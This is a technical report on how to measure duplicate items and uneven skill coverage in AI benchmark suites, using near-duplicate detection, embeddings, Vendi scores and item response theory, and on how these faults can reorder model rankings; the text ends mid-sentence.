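# Redundant items and uneven capability coverage in AI benchmark suites: how to measure them and how they affect model comparisons

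## What redundancy and uneven coverage are, and how one suite can have both

Researchers and developers compare AI models mainly by their scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a published set of questions or tasks with one headline score, usually the percentage that a model gets right. An item is one question or task together with its scoring rule. A suite is a collection of benchmarks, or of groups of items, whose scores people report side by side or average.

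A benchmark suite is redundant if, for example, it repeats almost the same question many times. Its coverage is uneven if it has very few items on a skill that matters. A headline score doesn't show either fault. The two often occur together, and either can change which model scores higher.

### How averaging gives each skill a weight

Most benchmark scores are computed from a table with one row for each model and one column for each item, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this table the score matrix in *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*. A model's accuracy is the mean of its row.

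Nobody sets weights for the different skills in this calculation, but it produces them anyway. If a benchmark has N items and nᵢ of them test skill i, then

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ, with wᵢ = nᵢ/N,

where aᵢ is the model's accuracy on skill i. Each skill weighs as much as its share of the items. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, give the example of a biology benchmark that spans microbiology, animals and plants. If most of the items are about one of these fields, a model that is good only at that field can look like a good biologist. Real benchmarks have this problem. MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, has dozens of subjects of very different lengths, and *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) argues that raw totals are for that reason not a fair summary of them.

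Averaging whole benchmarks instead of items creates the same problem between benchmarks. *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) studied 12 benchmarks for models that have to understand physical space, such as those that control robots. Two of the 12 test pointing at a location in an image and one tests spatial reasoning over video, so an equal average gives pointing 2/12 of the weight and video 1/12. That ratio reflects how many benchmarks people happened to publish. One of the pointing benchmarks, Where2Place, has 100 items, while MindCube, which tests whether a model can combine several views of a scene, has 21,154. In the equal average, a single Where2Place item therefore counts for about 200 times as much as a MindCube item. Pooling all the items would weight them equally but give MindCube more than half of the total score, so neither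 method is neutral. More elaborate scoring doesn't necessarily help. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits a statistical model to average benchmark scores, acknowledges that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two would in effect double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

### Three meanings of "redundancy"

The literature uses one word for three different properties, and a good deal of confusion comes from this.

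Two items are near-duplicates when their content is so alike that they test almost the same thing. In *VELD-QA*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for near-duplicates in benchmarks of questions about long documents. They turned each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and counted the questions with a close match elsewhere in the same benchmark. They estimated that 29.43% of questions had a close match in MMLongBench-Doc, 11.69% in LongDocURL and 2.55% in their own benchmark, VELD-QA.

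Response redundancy is the degree to which models' results on one item or benchmark predict their results on another, whatever the two contain. BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, contain different questions, but *BenchScope* (2026) found that they rank models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Wang and colleagues measure textual redundancy by comparing the texts of two items, and response redundancy by correlating the models' results on them.

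Surplus items are those beyond the number needed to rank a given set of models. *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) ranked models on random subsets of items from 18 benchmarks for models that take images as well as text, then compared these rankings with the full ranking. For most of the benchmarks, half of the items or fewer gave a correlation of 0.95, and the paper concluded that at least half of the items were redundant. It introduces this kind of redundancy as items that closely resemble others, but its procedure does not measure resemblance. A long test of entirely unrelated questions would give the same result, just as a poll of 2,000 people gives nearly the same answer as a poll of 4,000. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) also uses "redundancy" to mean surplus, and its "redundancy profile" plots ranking agreement against subset size.

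The number of surplus items also depends on the purpose. Zhang and colleagues needed over 90% of the items to predict the models' scores closely, and not only their order. They also needed more items to rank the 50 strongest models than to rank the 50 weakest.

I would not call these shades of one idea, because they call for different responses.

Removing a random half of the surplus items saves money but leaves each skill's share of the suite roughly unchanged, so it doesn't correct a distorted ranking. Removing near-duplicates does change the shares. Dropping one of two benchmarks that rank models alike is riskier, because the dropped benchmark may be the only test of some skill, and the two may not rank the next generation of models alike.

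### Coverage, targets and validity

Coverage is how a suite's items are spread over the capabilities it is meant to measure. A capability here is a skill that an item requires, as defined by a stated list. Without such a list, nobody can tell which capabilities are missing. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) took its list from categories in the EU AI Act and sorted existing benchmark questions under them. Of the questions about capabilities, 9,502 (81.3%) were about processing several kinds of input, such as text and images. Five were about autonomy, and none were about evading human oversight, self-replication, or AI research and development.

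In this report, coverage is uneven when it differs from a target distribution, which is the share of items or weight that each capability ought to have given the suite's purpose. The target shares don't have to be equal. A suite for choosing a coding assistant, for example, should be mostly about code. Someone has to choose the target and defend it.

A benchmark suite can easily have both redundancy and gaps. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) took its list of concepts from features inside a language model and checked ten common benchmarks against that list. Most concepts had low coverage, and the benchmarks overlapped substantially with one another.

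Redundancy and uneven coverage both affect validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for the claim people make with it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes one part of validity, content validity, as whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of the thing measured. Uneven coverage is a failure of content validity. But a suite with no duplicates and perfect coverage can still be invalid for other reasons, which counting duplicates or skills would not reveal. For example, VSI-Bench tests spatial understanding with questions about videos of rooms, and some of the questions ask how many objects of a certain kind are present. *ReVSI* (2026) found that always answering "2" scores 62% on those questions.

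### One suite with both faults

Take an invented suite of 100 items, of which 70 require skill A, 20 require skill B and 10 require skill C. Two models, X and Y, get these results:

| Model | Skill A (70 items) | Skill B (20 items) | Skill C (10 items) | All 100 items | Equal weight per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 56 (80%) | 12 (60%) | 2 (20%) | 70% | 53.3% |
| Y | 49 (70%) | 14 (70%) | 6 (60%) | 69% | 66.7% |

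X leads by one item in 100 on the plain average, a gap that could easily be luck. If each skill counts equally, Y leads by more than 13 points.

The correct order depends on how much each skill should count. X is 10 points better on A, 10 points worse on B and 40 points worse on C, so it comes out ahead only if the weight on A is greater than the weight on B plus four times the weight on C. Weights of 70, 20 and 10 narrowly meet this condition, because 70 is greater than 20 + 4 × 10 = 60. If the suite is for a product where seven requests in ten call on skill A, those weights are the right target and the coverage is appropriate. The same weights are hard to defend if the suite is used to claim that X is the better model overall.

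Suppose that 40 of the 70 A items are variants of four questions, with ten variants of each, such as the same word problems with the names and numbers changed. X can solve all four questions, so it gets all 40 items right. Y can solve two, so it gets 20 right. On the other 30 A items, Y gets 29 right and X gets 16. Counting each question once leaves 34 items on A and 64 in the whole suite. X then has 20 + 12 + 2 = 34 right, or 53.1%, and Y has 31 + 14 + 6 = 51, or 79.7%.

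Either fault alone is therefore enough to reverse the order, and the two interact. Removing the copies lowers skill A's share of the items from 70% to 53%, so duplication caused part of the uneven coverage. Weighting the skills equally doesn't remove the copies, so four questions still determine 40/70, or 57%, of the score on A. With both corrections, Y leads by 73.7% to 46.3%.

The example is extreme in assuming that a model solves either all ten variants of a question or none. Bean and colleagues point out that real models are sensitive to small changes in wording, and they suggest adding such variations on purpose to make results more robust. When a model solves only some of the variants, the ten together give more information than one question would, though less than ten separate questions.

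Something similar happens with real suites. When Navasardyan and Davtyan merged each of two pairs of closely matching benchmarks into a single column, 22 of their 51 models moved by three or more places. This shows how much a model's rank can depend on what goes into the average. Navasardyan and Davtyan don't present the merged ranking as the correct one, because merging is also a choice.

### Why the faults arise

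Templates are the most obvious source of near-duplicates. A template is a question with slots that a program fills with different objects, names or numbers, so it can produce thousands of items with almost no extra effort. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, classed 14 of 60 text benchmarks as templated. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking in Space*, generated most of the questions in VSI-Bench by filling templates from existing descriptions of the objects in each room.

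Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks. They found that 12.3% chose items only by convenience, using whatever datasets were readily available, and another 27.0% did so in part. Benchmarks that share a source can inherit the same gaps and mistakes. VSI-Bench took its videos and object descriptions from three collections of 3D room scans, and *ReVSI* traced many of the benchmark's wrong answers to errors in those scans and their labels.

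Reusing documents within a benchmark may contribute as much to repetition as templates do. People wrote all the questions in MMLongBench-Doc, yet it had the highest repetition rate of the three document benchmarks above. The three rank in the same order by repetition rate as by questions per document, with about 8 for MMLongBench-Doc, 5.9 for LongDocURL and 2.6 for VELD-QA. Three benchmarks are too few to establish how much reuse matters, but writing questions by hand clearly doesn't guarantee that they won't be repetitive.

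Annotation cost probably explains part of the uneven coverage, though the evidence here is thinner. VSI-Bench has 5,130 questions in eight tasks, according to *Towards Visuospatial Cognition via Hierarchical Fusion of Visual Experts* (2025). *ReVSI* counts between 565 and 968 questions in each of six tasks, 4,648 in total, which leaves 482 for the other two, room size and route planning. Route planning is the only task that needed human annotators to write the questions. Room size also has few questions even though it did not need them, perhaps because a video has only one total floor area to ask about, so annotation cost can't explain all of the unevenness. *A2Eval* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the coverage of benchmarks for embodied AI as "redundant yet sparse" and also attributes this to tasks that are easy to annotate, but it did not measure annotation cost.

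### The order of an audit

The order of an audit matters because copies inflate every later count. The auditor first compares the contents of the items to find near-duplicates, then looks for redundancy in the models' answers, which can reveal links that aren't apparent from the wording. These results let the auditor work out how many independent items the suite is equivalent to and measure how much its benchmarks overlap. The auditor labels the capabilities each item requires and compares their shares with a target only after this. In the invented suite, doing so first would have put A at 70% instead of 53%. Next, the auditor tests whether the faults change the ranking of the models, since a fault that doesn't may not be worth fixing. Finally, the auditor judges how much the statistics show about validity, then decides whether to reweight the items, remove some or write new ones.

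## Find near-duplicate items by comparing their content

A search for near-duplicates starts with quick, certain comparisons, then moves to ones that take more work and need judgement. The auditor normalises the text, matches exact copies, matches overlapping runs of words, compares embeddings, joins the matches into clusters, and reads a sample of the doubtful pairs. The later steps find duplicates that the earlier ones miss, but they also bring in pairs that aren't duplicates.

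Three invented physics items show why no single comparison is enough:

1. A projectile leaves the Earth's surface straight up at 20 metres per second. How high does it rise, ignoring air resistance?
2. A projectile leaves the Earth's surface straight up at 20,000 metres per second. How high does it rise, ignoring air resistance?
3. Someone throws a stone vertically from ground level with an initial speed of 20 m/s. Neglecting drag, find its maximum altitude.

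Items 1 and 3 are the same question, and one school formula gives about 20 metres for both. Item 2 differs from item 1 by a single number, but its speed of 20,000 metres per second exceeds Earth's escape velocity of roughly 11,200, so the projectile never stops rising. A model that applies the school formula here gets the item wrong. A good method should match item 1 with item 3 and keep item 2 separate, but comparing words matches items 1 and 2 and separates item 3.

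### Matching words

Normalising text removes differences in form that don't affect the content. In *Physics-R1*, Yang (2026) converted physics problems to lower case, removed formatting commands and brackets, and collapsed repeated spaces. It is safer to leave numbers, units and words like "not" unchanged, since two items may differ only in these. A program then computes a hash, a short code derived from the text, for each normalised item. Identical texts have identical hashes, so the program can find exact copies without comparing every pair.

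For partial copies, the program lists every run of five consecutive words in each item and compares the two lists. The measure is the Jaccard overlap,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of runs the items share divided by the number of different runs in the two together. Item 1 has 21 words and therefore 17 runs. Changing the speed alters five of them, so items 1 and 2 share 12 runs out of 22, and J = 0.55. Yang flagged pairs at 0.4 or above, which would include this one. Items 1 and 3 share no run at all, so J = 0.

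The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. A benchmark of 5,000 items has 12.5 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can handle, but a pool of 500,000 has 125 billion. MinHash is a shortcut for large pools. It assigns each distinct run of words a pseudo-random number and keeps only the smallest number in each item. Every run in the two items combined is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the items' minimums match exactly when the run with the smallest number occurs in both. The probability that they match is therefore J. Repeating this with 128 different numberings gives each item 128 minimums, and the share that match estimates J, with a standard error of about 0.04 when J is 0.4.

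MinHash alone still requires comparing every pair. Locality-sensitive hashing reduces the number of comparisons by splitting the 128 minimums into bands and comparing only items that match on an entire band. With 32 bands of four, a pair with J = 0.8 is almost certain to be compared, while a pair with J = 0.4 has a 56% chance, so the number and size of the bands have to suit the cut-off. *Gate AI* (2026), which used the method to group similar prompts in a security evaluation, reports that the computation grows almost in proportion to the number of prompts, but acknowledges that the method misses heavily paraphrased ones. For a single benchmark of a few thousand items, I would skip MinHash and compute J directly.

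### Comparing meanings

Embeddings can catch rewording. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v,

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. One pair of physics problems in Yang's audit had a word overlap of only 0.31, below the cut-off, but a cosine of 0.91.

Yang's audit looked for test problems in training data rather than repeats within one benchmark, but the detection problem is the same. Word overlap matched 3.3% of 1,679 problems collected for training to a set of 500 test problems, and every match was an exact copy after normalising. Comparing embeddings as well, with a cut-off of 0.85, raised the share to 8.8%.

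Embeddings also match problems that merely share a topic. For a larger training collection, SciInstruct, word overlap found no matches with any of six public test sets, while embeddings produced 4,846 candidate pairs. A language model then read both problems in each pair and classed only 134 pairs as real near-duplicates, so reporting the raw embedding matches would have overstated the number by a factor of 36. The 134 is itself uncertain, because Yang only spot-checked the model's judgments rather than testing them against a set of human labels.

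The judge's instructions also affect which items count as duplicates. Yang's definition includes a "numeric variation of the same problem". This is reasonable for one pair the audit found, two versions of an anti-reflection coating problem with slightly different glass. But applying the definition mechanically would also count items 1 and 2 above as duplicates. A judge, human or model, needs to check whether the new number changes the method for solving the problem.

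How much these looser comparisons add depends on how the duplicates arose. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, audited collections of image captions with human ratings, which researchers use to train and test automatic caption scorers. They first counted only exact matches, with identical pixels and captions. One training set, Spica, contained 68.4% of another collection's test set, and three other overlaps came to 50.2%, 43.3% and 24.4%. When they also matched copies of a photograph saved in different files, and captions that differed by a character or two, all four shares rose by less than one percentage point.

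This is probably because these collections had reused the same records, so the copies were exact. The relaxed rule still required captions to match almost letter for letter, so it would have missed paraphrased captions. The result is good evidence that exact matching finds copied records, but it doesn't measure how many paraphrases there were.

The choice of what to count affected the measured overlap more than the matching rule did. The 68.4% figure counts individual ratings, and some captions have eight ratings. The overlap is 32% when each image-caption pair is counted once.

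### Which fields to compare

An item can have a question, answer options, a correct answer, and an image or video. Comparing only the questions is easy, but it can make very different items look like near-duplicates. Every item in ExAct, a benchmark about skilled physical activities, asks nearly the same question: which expert commentary correctly assesses the performance in a video. The sport, the technique and the mistake appear only in the options and the video.

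Comparing only the images can overcount duplicates. In the caption audit, almost half the samples in one older benchmark used an image that also occurred in the Spica training set, but only one sample matched in both image and caption. I would record matches on each field separately, and count two items as near-duplicates only if everything that determines the answer matches.

For images, a hash of the pixels finds identical copies but misses copies that someone has re-saved or resized. A perceptual hash changes little under such edits. *Pixelis* (2026) treats two images as near-duplicates if their perceptual hashes differ in at most eight bits, then uses embeddings to find others. It doesn't count pairs that share a background but have different objects in the foreground. *FineVision* (2025) set its image similarity cut-off at 0.95 after manual tuning. Charts with the same template but different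 numbers, the visual equivalent of items 1 and 2, still scored just above the cut-off, and some matching hand drawings scored just below it.

Videos are often compared by averaging the embeddings of many frames, but this makes long videos look alike, because the average over many scenes drifts towards the average of all videos. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore set a separate similarity cut-off for each of seven ranges of length, chosen so that random pairs of videos would match equally often in every range. The cut-offs ran from 0.853 for clips of 10 to 30 seconds to 0.975 for videos over half an hour. A single cut-off of 0.90 would have reduced the longest videos to 685 distinct scenes instead of 1,353.

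### Setting the threshold and checking it by hand

The cut-off can change the share of items flagged more than any other choice. In Yang's sample of 1,679 problems, a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.90 flagged 4.7%, 0.85 flagged 8.8%, and 0.80 flagged 27.1%. Changing the word-overlap cut-off between 0.3 and 0.5 made no difference.

A threshold doesn't carry over from one embedding model to another. On a larger pool, Yang's usual model flagged 763 problems at 0.85, while a model from OpenAI flagged 514, all of them among the 763. At 0.95 they flagged nearly the same number, 520 and 506. *CREDENCE* (2026) tested BGE-large, the text model that Song and colleagues also used, on short factual claims. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 raised the measured redundancy by 10 to 11 percentage points, largely by matching different claims that shared vocabulary. Real paraphrases scored about 0.93 to 0.95.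 The results changed little between 0.90 and 0.95, so the common choice of 0.9 is defensible for this model, though it is the loosest threshold in the stable range.

The auditor therefore has to read some pairs. The most useful are those just above and below the threshold, because pairs with similarity near 1 are nearly always duplicates. In Yang's audit, the judge confirmed every pair at 0.95 or above but only 1.5% of those just over the 0.85 threshold. The auditor can sort the pairs into narrow bands of similarity, read about 50 from each, and multiply the share of real duplicates by the number of pairs in the band. If 5 of the 50 are duplicates in a band of 2,000 pairs, the estimate is 200 duplicates, with a 95% range of roughly 90 to 430. The auditor can use the bands below the threshold to estimate how many duplicates it misses.

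Reading pairs won't reveal response redundancy, which has to be measured from the models' results.

### Joining matches into clusters

Pairs of matches have to become groups before anyone can count or remove copies. The simplest rule puts two items in the same cluster if any chain of matches connects them. Take these three questions about a video of a home:

- How many chairs are in the kitchen?
- How many chairs are near the kitchen door?
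- How far is the nearest chair from the kitchen door?

If the first item matches the second and the second matches the third, the chain puts all three in one cluster, even though the first asks for a count and the third for a distance. Similarity can fall quickly along such a chain. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. Two such steps in the same direction give an angle of 52 degrees and a cosine of 0.62, and three give a cosine of 0.22. A large benchmark written from a few templates has many intermediate items, so long chains are a risk.

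A stricter rule than chaining requires every pair of items in a cluster to pass the threshold. A compromise is to compare each item only with the first member, or leader, of each cluster, as Song and colleagues did when they grouped videos by scene. Any two items in a cluster are then at most two steps apart, but the clusters depend on the order of the items. I would use the strict rule before removing anything, because a wrongly merged item is lost from the benchmark. Chaining is fine for listing groups to inspect.

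Some methods group items whether or not they match. In *Less Is More*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted 109,043 questions about telecommunications standards into 100 clusters, averaging about 1,090 questions each. They found that 68.3% of the questions were within a distance of 0.5 of their cluster's centre, and took this to mean that a large part of the set was "semantically similar or near-duplicate". But two questions on opposite sides of a centre, each 0.5 away, can have a cosine of only 0.5. The 68.3% measures how close questions are to the 100 cluster centres, so it is not comparable with a count of pairs whose cosine is above 0.9.

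An auditor must also decide how much weight to give each cluster. *YourBench* (2025), a tool that generates benchmarks from documents, clusters questions at a cosine similarity of 0.9 and keeps one from each cluster. It then weights that question by the size of the cluster, on the grounds that frequently questioned concepts are important. An auditor who regards the repeats as accidental would instead give each cluster the same weight.

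### The Video-Index audit and its two definitions

In the largest audit of this kind, Song and colleagues examined 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks and reported that near-duplicate questions make up at least half the items in 63 of them. Yet when they filtered near-duplicates from samples of about 300 items per benchmark earlier in the same study, they removed only 368 of 34,274 items (1.1%).

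The two figures are based on different definitions of a near-duplicate. For the 63 benchmarks, two items are near-duplicates if their question texts have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 under BGE-large and a second text model confirms the match. This definition ignores the video, options and answer. For the 1.1% figure, two items must also have the same video file, options and answer. The table compares the two counts for six benchmarks.

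| Benchmark | Items sampled | Removed under the strict definition | Near-duplicates by question text | Effective items per 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReactHuman | 297 | 0 | 100% | 2 |
| iSafetyBench | 299 | 0 | 98.6% | 10 |
| VSI-Bench | 300 | 4 | 97.8% | 15 |
| EgoSchema | 300 | 0 | 66.0% | 24 |
| VURB | 300 | 76 | 60.9% | 44 |
| Video-MME-v2 | 300 | 0 | 15.0% | 62 |

(The last column is the Vendi score, explained below.)

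In the clearest case, ReactHuman, all items share one question template and so match each other by text, but no two sampled items had the same video, options and answer.

Sample size probably also explains part of the gap. The text-based count must cover pools larger than 300 items, because one item in 300 is already 0.3%, too coarse to give a share like the 99.9% for LEMONADE, another of the benchmarks. A small sample often includes only one item from a duplicate pair. If a benchmark of 5,000 items contained two copies each of 2,500 questions, a random sample of 300 would include only about nine complete pairs. Removing one item from each pair would take out 3% of the sample, although every item in the full benchmark has a duplicate. Sample size can't explain the gap for ReactHuman, where any two items match by text.

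Neither definition is right for every purpose. The strict one misses a pair of questions in TimeScope, a benchmark of long videos, about what a girl does after getting a cup of coffee. They have the same six options and the same answer, but the video files don't match because one lasts an hour and the other three minutes. The two may be different tasks if the benchmark is testing whether a model can find an event in a longer video. But a model already exposed to the first answer could get the second right without using the video.

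Song and colleagues also ran a test that helps separate harmless repetition from repetition that gives away answers. They gave simple programs other items from the benchmark, with answers, and measured how far the programs could beat chance without watching the video. On FineBench, copying the answer to the most similar earlier question beat chance by 69 percentage points. On IntPhys 2, the best program beat chance by about one point. Both benchmarks are 100% near-duplicates by question text, but only in FineBench do repeated questions tend to have the same answers.

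I read the 63 as the number of benchmarks that repeat much of their question wording, and the 1.1% as a low estimate of how often they repeat whole items.

The same caution applies to another headline result. When Song and colleagues weighted each item by one over the size of its duplicate cluster, accuracy moved by more than 1% on 93 benchmarks. With C clusters this weighting gives

score = (1/C) × Σ (accuracy within each cluster),

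so a question with ten copies counts once. The 93 shows that repeated questions are often easier or harder than the rest. But 1% is a low bar, since the study puts the sampling margin of a 300-item accuracy at about 5%. The result also concerns accuracy, and a shift that affects all models equally leaves their order alone. And if clusters rest on question text alone, a question that the benchmark asks about 500 different videos counts no more than one it asks once. That may be a worse weighting than the original.

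The duplicates between benchmarks are easier to interpret. PAI-Bench-U and PhysicalAI share 191 questions, nearly two-thirds of the items sampled from each, and 190 of these match word for word. Scores on the two benchmarks are almost identical under every condition tested. Song and colleagues cite the same paper for both and list 1,214 items in each, so they are probably two releases of one benchmark. KFS-Bench and LongVideoBench share another 131 questions, which count twice in a suite that averages scores from both.

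### What the Vendi score adds

Counting duplicates requires a threshold. The Vendi score avoids one by using all the similarities at once. For n items, let K be the table of similarities between every pair, with 1 on the diagonal, and let λ₁, …, λₙ be the eigenvalues of K/n. Then

VS = exp(−Σ λₖ ln λₖ).

The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can be treated as shares, and the formula converts them into an equivalent number of equal shares. If no item resembles any other, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. If all items are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the score is 1. A set of 25 unrelated questions with eight copies of each scores 25.

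Song and colleagues defined the similarity of two items as the cosine similarity of their videos multiplied by that of their questions. In draws of 200 items, the median benchmark had 32 "effective items", and 39 benchmarks had 20 or fewer. Song and colleagues attribute the reduction to duplicates.

The score can be just as low without any duplicates. The following calculation is my own, not theirs. Take 200 items in which every pair has a similarity of exactly 0.5. One eigenvalue is (1 + 199 × 0.5)/200 = 0.5025, and the other 199 are each 0.5/200 = 0.0025. The score is

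exp(−0.5025 ln 0.5025 − 199 × 0.0025 ln 0.0025) = exp(0.346 + 2.981) ≈ 28.

A benchmark in which every pair of items has a similarity of 0.47 scores 32, the reported median. A benchmark of 32 unrelated questions with about six copies of each also scores 32, so the score alone doesn't distinguish them. The first benchmark has no near-duplicates, because a product of 0.5 corresponds to video and question cosines of about 0.71 each, well below the 0.9 cut-off.

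In the audit, Video-MME has the lowest share of near-duplicate questions, 5.3%, yet it scores only 53 out of 200, and the highest score for any benchmark is 70. Much of the drop from 200 must therefore come from the moderate similarity that these embedding models assign to any two questions about videos.

Benchmark rankings by Vendi score are more trustworthy than the scores themselves. When Song and colleagues replaced both embedding models, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the old one. To find out whether duplicates cause a low score, an auditor can keep one item from each cluster and recompute the score. In the set of 25 questions with eight copies each, this cuts the item count from 200 to 25 while the score stays at 25, so the score now equals the item count. The uniform set has no duplicates to remove, so its score stays at 28 for 200 items. The Vendi score is not a statistical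 effective sample size, which depends on how models' results vary and not on how similar the questions look.

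## Find redundancy in the models' answers

Two questions with no words or subject in common can still have almost identical results, with nearly every model either passing both or failing both. The second question then adds little to a comparison of those models. To find such pairs, the auditor compares the columns of the score matrix, which has one column per item.

Two items with matching columns aren't necessarily duplicates. They may only require the same skill, or strong models may pass both because they are strong overall. This step mostly involves telling these cases apart.

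### Correlating the results on two items

Suppose a share p₁ of the models gets one item right, p₂ gets another right, and p₁₂ gets both right. The correlation between the two columns is

r = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

The product p₁p₂ is the share of models that would pass both items if the results were unrelated. If 60 of 100 models pass each item, r is 1 when the same 60 pass both, and 0 when 36 pass both.

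Wang and colleagues call this correlation "ranking redundancy", although an item marked right or wrong only sorts the models into two groups. They use it in EssenceBench, their method for shrinking benchmarks. A filter goes through the items in their original order and drops an item if its text embedding or its column of results is too similar to that of any earlier item, with a separate threshold for each. Many MMLU items resemble one another in both text and results, so Wang and colleagues loosened the thresholds for that benchmark to avoid removing too many items.

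The filter's formula compares each item with every earlier one, including those it has already dropped, so it has the chaining problem described above. In the kitchen chairs example, the filter drops the second question because it matches the first, and the third because it matches the second, even though no remaining question resembles the third.

The two problems that Wang and colleagues find closest in text are both about the sizes of three lockers. One gives the size of the smallest locker and asks for the largest, and the other does the reverse. The two closest in results are a problem about silver and gold pesos and one about a student's points on a history test. Wang and colleagues explain this match by noting that both problems take several steps of arithmetic, but a reader wouldn't call them duplicates.

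After filtering, EssenceBench searches for a small subset of items that predicts each model's full score. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best subsets found so far. The main result is for HellaSwag, a benchmark of about 10,000 items on choosing the most plausible ending to a passage. Wang and colleagues report in their abstract that a 50-item subset keeps 95% of models within 5% of their original rank (20 places in a list of 400 models).

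The detailed results are weaker. With 50 items, 73.8% of models stay within 5% and 94.6% within 10%. Staying within 5% for at least 95% of models takes about 150 items, which is a reduction by a factor of more than 60 rather than 200.

Little of this reduction depends on finding duplicates. In the same experiments, 50 randomly selected HellaSwag items predicted full scores with a typical error of 2.6 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for 50 items selected by EssenceBench. With 500 items, the errors were 0.8 and 0.5. Careful selection reduces the error, more so on some other benchmarks, but a random sample could not come this close if the method worked mainly by removing duplicates.

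### Removing the effect of overall ability

Raw correlations between items overstate duplication because models differ in overall ability. Suppose half of the models are strong and pass each of two items 90% of the time, the other half are weak and pass each 30% of the time, and the items are uncorrelated within each group. Overall, 60% of models pass each item. The share passing both is the average of 0.9² and 0.3², or 45%, instead of the 36% expected by chance, so the correlation across all models is r = 0.09/0.24 = 0.375. If the two groups passed 95% and 5% of the time, r would be 0.81.

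A fixed threshold on the raw correlation therefore removes more items when the auditor includes a wider range of models. That range may be the only reason the pesos and the history test are correlated.

Raw correlation can also miss duplicates. If 90% of models pass one version of a question and 50% pass a harder version, the correlation can't exceed 0.33, even if every model that passes the harder version also passes the easier one.

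The usual correction comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that testing specialists developed for human exams. In the version that Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, apply to AI benchmarks, the probability that model i answers item j correctly is

Pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aⱼθᵢ + bⱼ))).

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is how easy the item is, and aⱼ is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Software estimates all three from the score matrix.

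The auditor then subtracts each predicted probability from the actual result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) to get a residual. A model with a 90% chance of passing an item has a residual of 0.1 if it passes and −0.9 if it fails. The correlation between two items' residuals across all models is called Yen's Q₃. It should be close to zero for unrelated items. If the items are copies, a model that unexpectedly fails one will tend to fail the other, and Q₃ will be high.

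A high Q₃ shows that two items are linked, but not why. *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017), a study of a science test for students, looked for pairs with a Q₃ above 0.20 or below −0.20. Three pairs passed this threshold because one question built on the other. Another item had high values with several others, for reasons the researchers could not identify. They also stressed that a high value doesn't make an item bad.

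*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) fitted a similar statistical model, with an allowance for guessing, to leaderboard results for more than 3,000 AI models. The statistical model fit the results as a whole well on HellaSwag and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and acceptably on three other benchmarks.

A good overall fit doesn't rule out duplicate items, because a few strongly linked pairs barely affect a fit statistic for the whole benchmark. An auditor still has to compute Q₃ for each pair of items.

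That takes many models, and most auditors have far fewer than 3,000. With 50 models, the correlation between two unrelated columns has a standard error of about 0.14, so about 16% of unrelated pairs would have correlations above 0.20 or below -0.20 by chance. A benchmark of 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs, so it would produce about 80,000 false alarms.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) deals with a similar problem, since it has only 48 answers per question to check whether the criteria in a grading rubric overlap. It estimates the quality of each answer without the two criteria being tested, so that they can't influence the estimate. It also simulates results from the fitted model, which assumes no link between criteria beyond answer quality, and uses the residual correlations in the simulated data as a baseline. Both steps would work equally well for benchmark items. Without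 such a baseline, I would treat a Q₃ of 0.20 from a few dozen models as no evidence of redundancy.

A single number may also not describe a model's ability. Suppose a mathematics benchmark mixes algebra and geometry, and some models are unusually good at geometry. Two unrelated geometry problems will then have correlated residuals, because the single ability estimate doesn't capture the extra skill. Ramprasath's *How Many Items Do You Really Need?* fitted statistical models with one and two abilities to six benchmarks. Two abilities fitted better on all six by one standard criterion, but another, which penalises complexity more heavily, favoured the simplest one-ability model on all six.

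*AI Cartography* (2026) describes a redundancy test that allows for several abilities. It starts from a statistical model in which items are linked only through those abilities, then measures how much the fit would improve if one particular pair had an extra link. Allowing for more abilities reduces false alarms from shared skills, but it can also hide real duplicates, because a large enough cluster of copies looks just like a separate ability and the model may fit it as one.

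Two items with a high residual correlation are probably duplicates if their content is also similar. If their content differs, the likely explanation is a shared skill, source or shortcut, and the auditor should read both items before removing either. Similar content with a low residual correlation suggests that a small change in wording has produced a different task, as with the two projectile questions. *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis* (2026) tests a measure of content similarity by checking whether it predicts residual correlations in human assessments.

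### Comparing one model's predictions

Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose a measure called predictive similarity, which needs only one model. When a language model answers a question, it gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Predictive similarity compares these probabilities for two questions instead of comparing the results.

For each question, the method feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time, records its probabilities for the next token at each step, and averages them into a single distribution p. The similarity of questions i and j is

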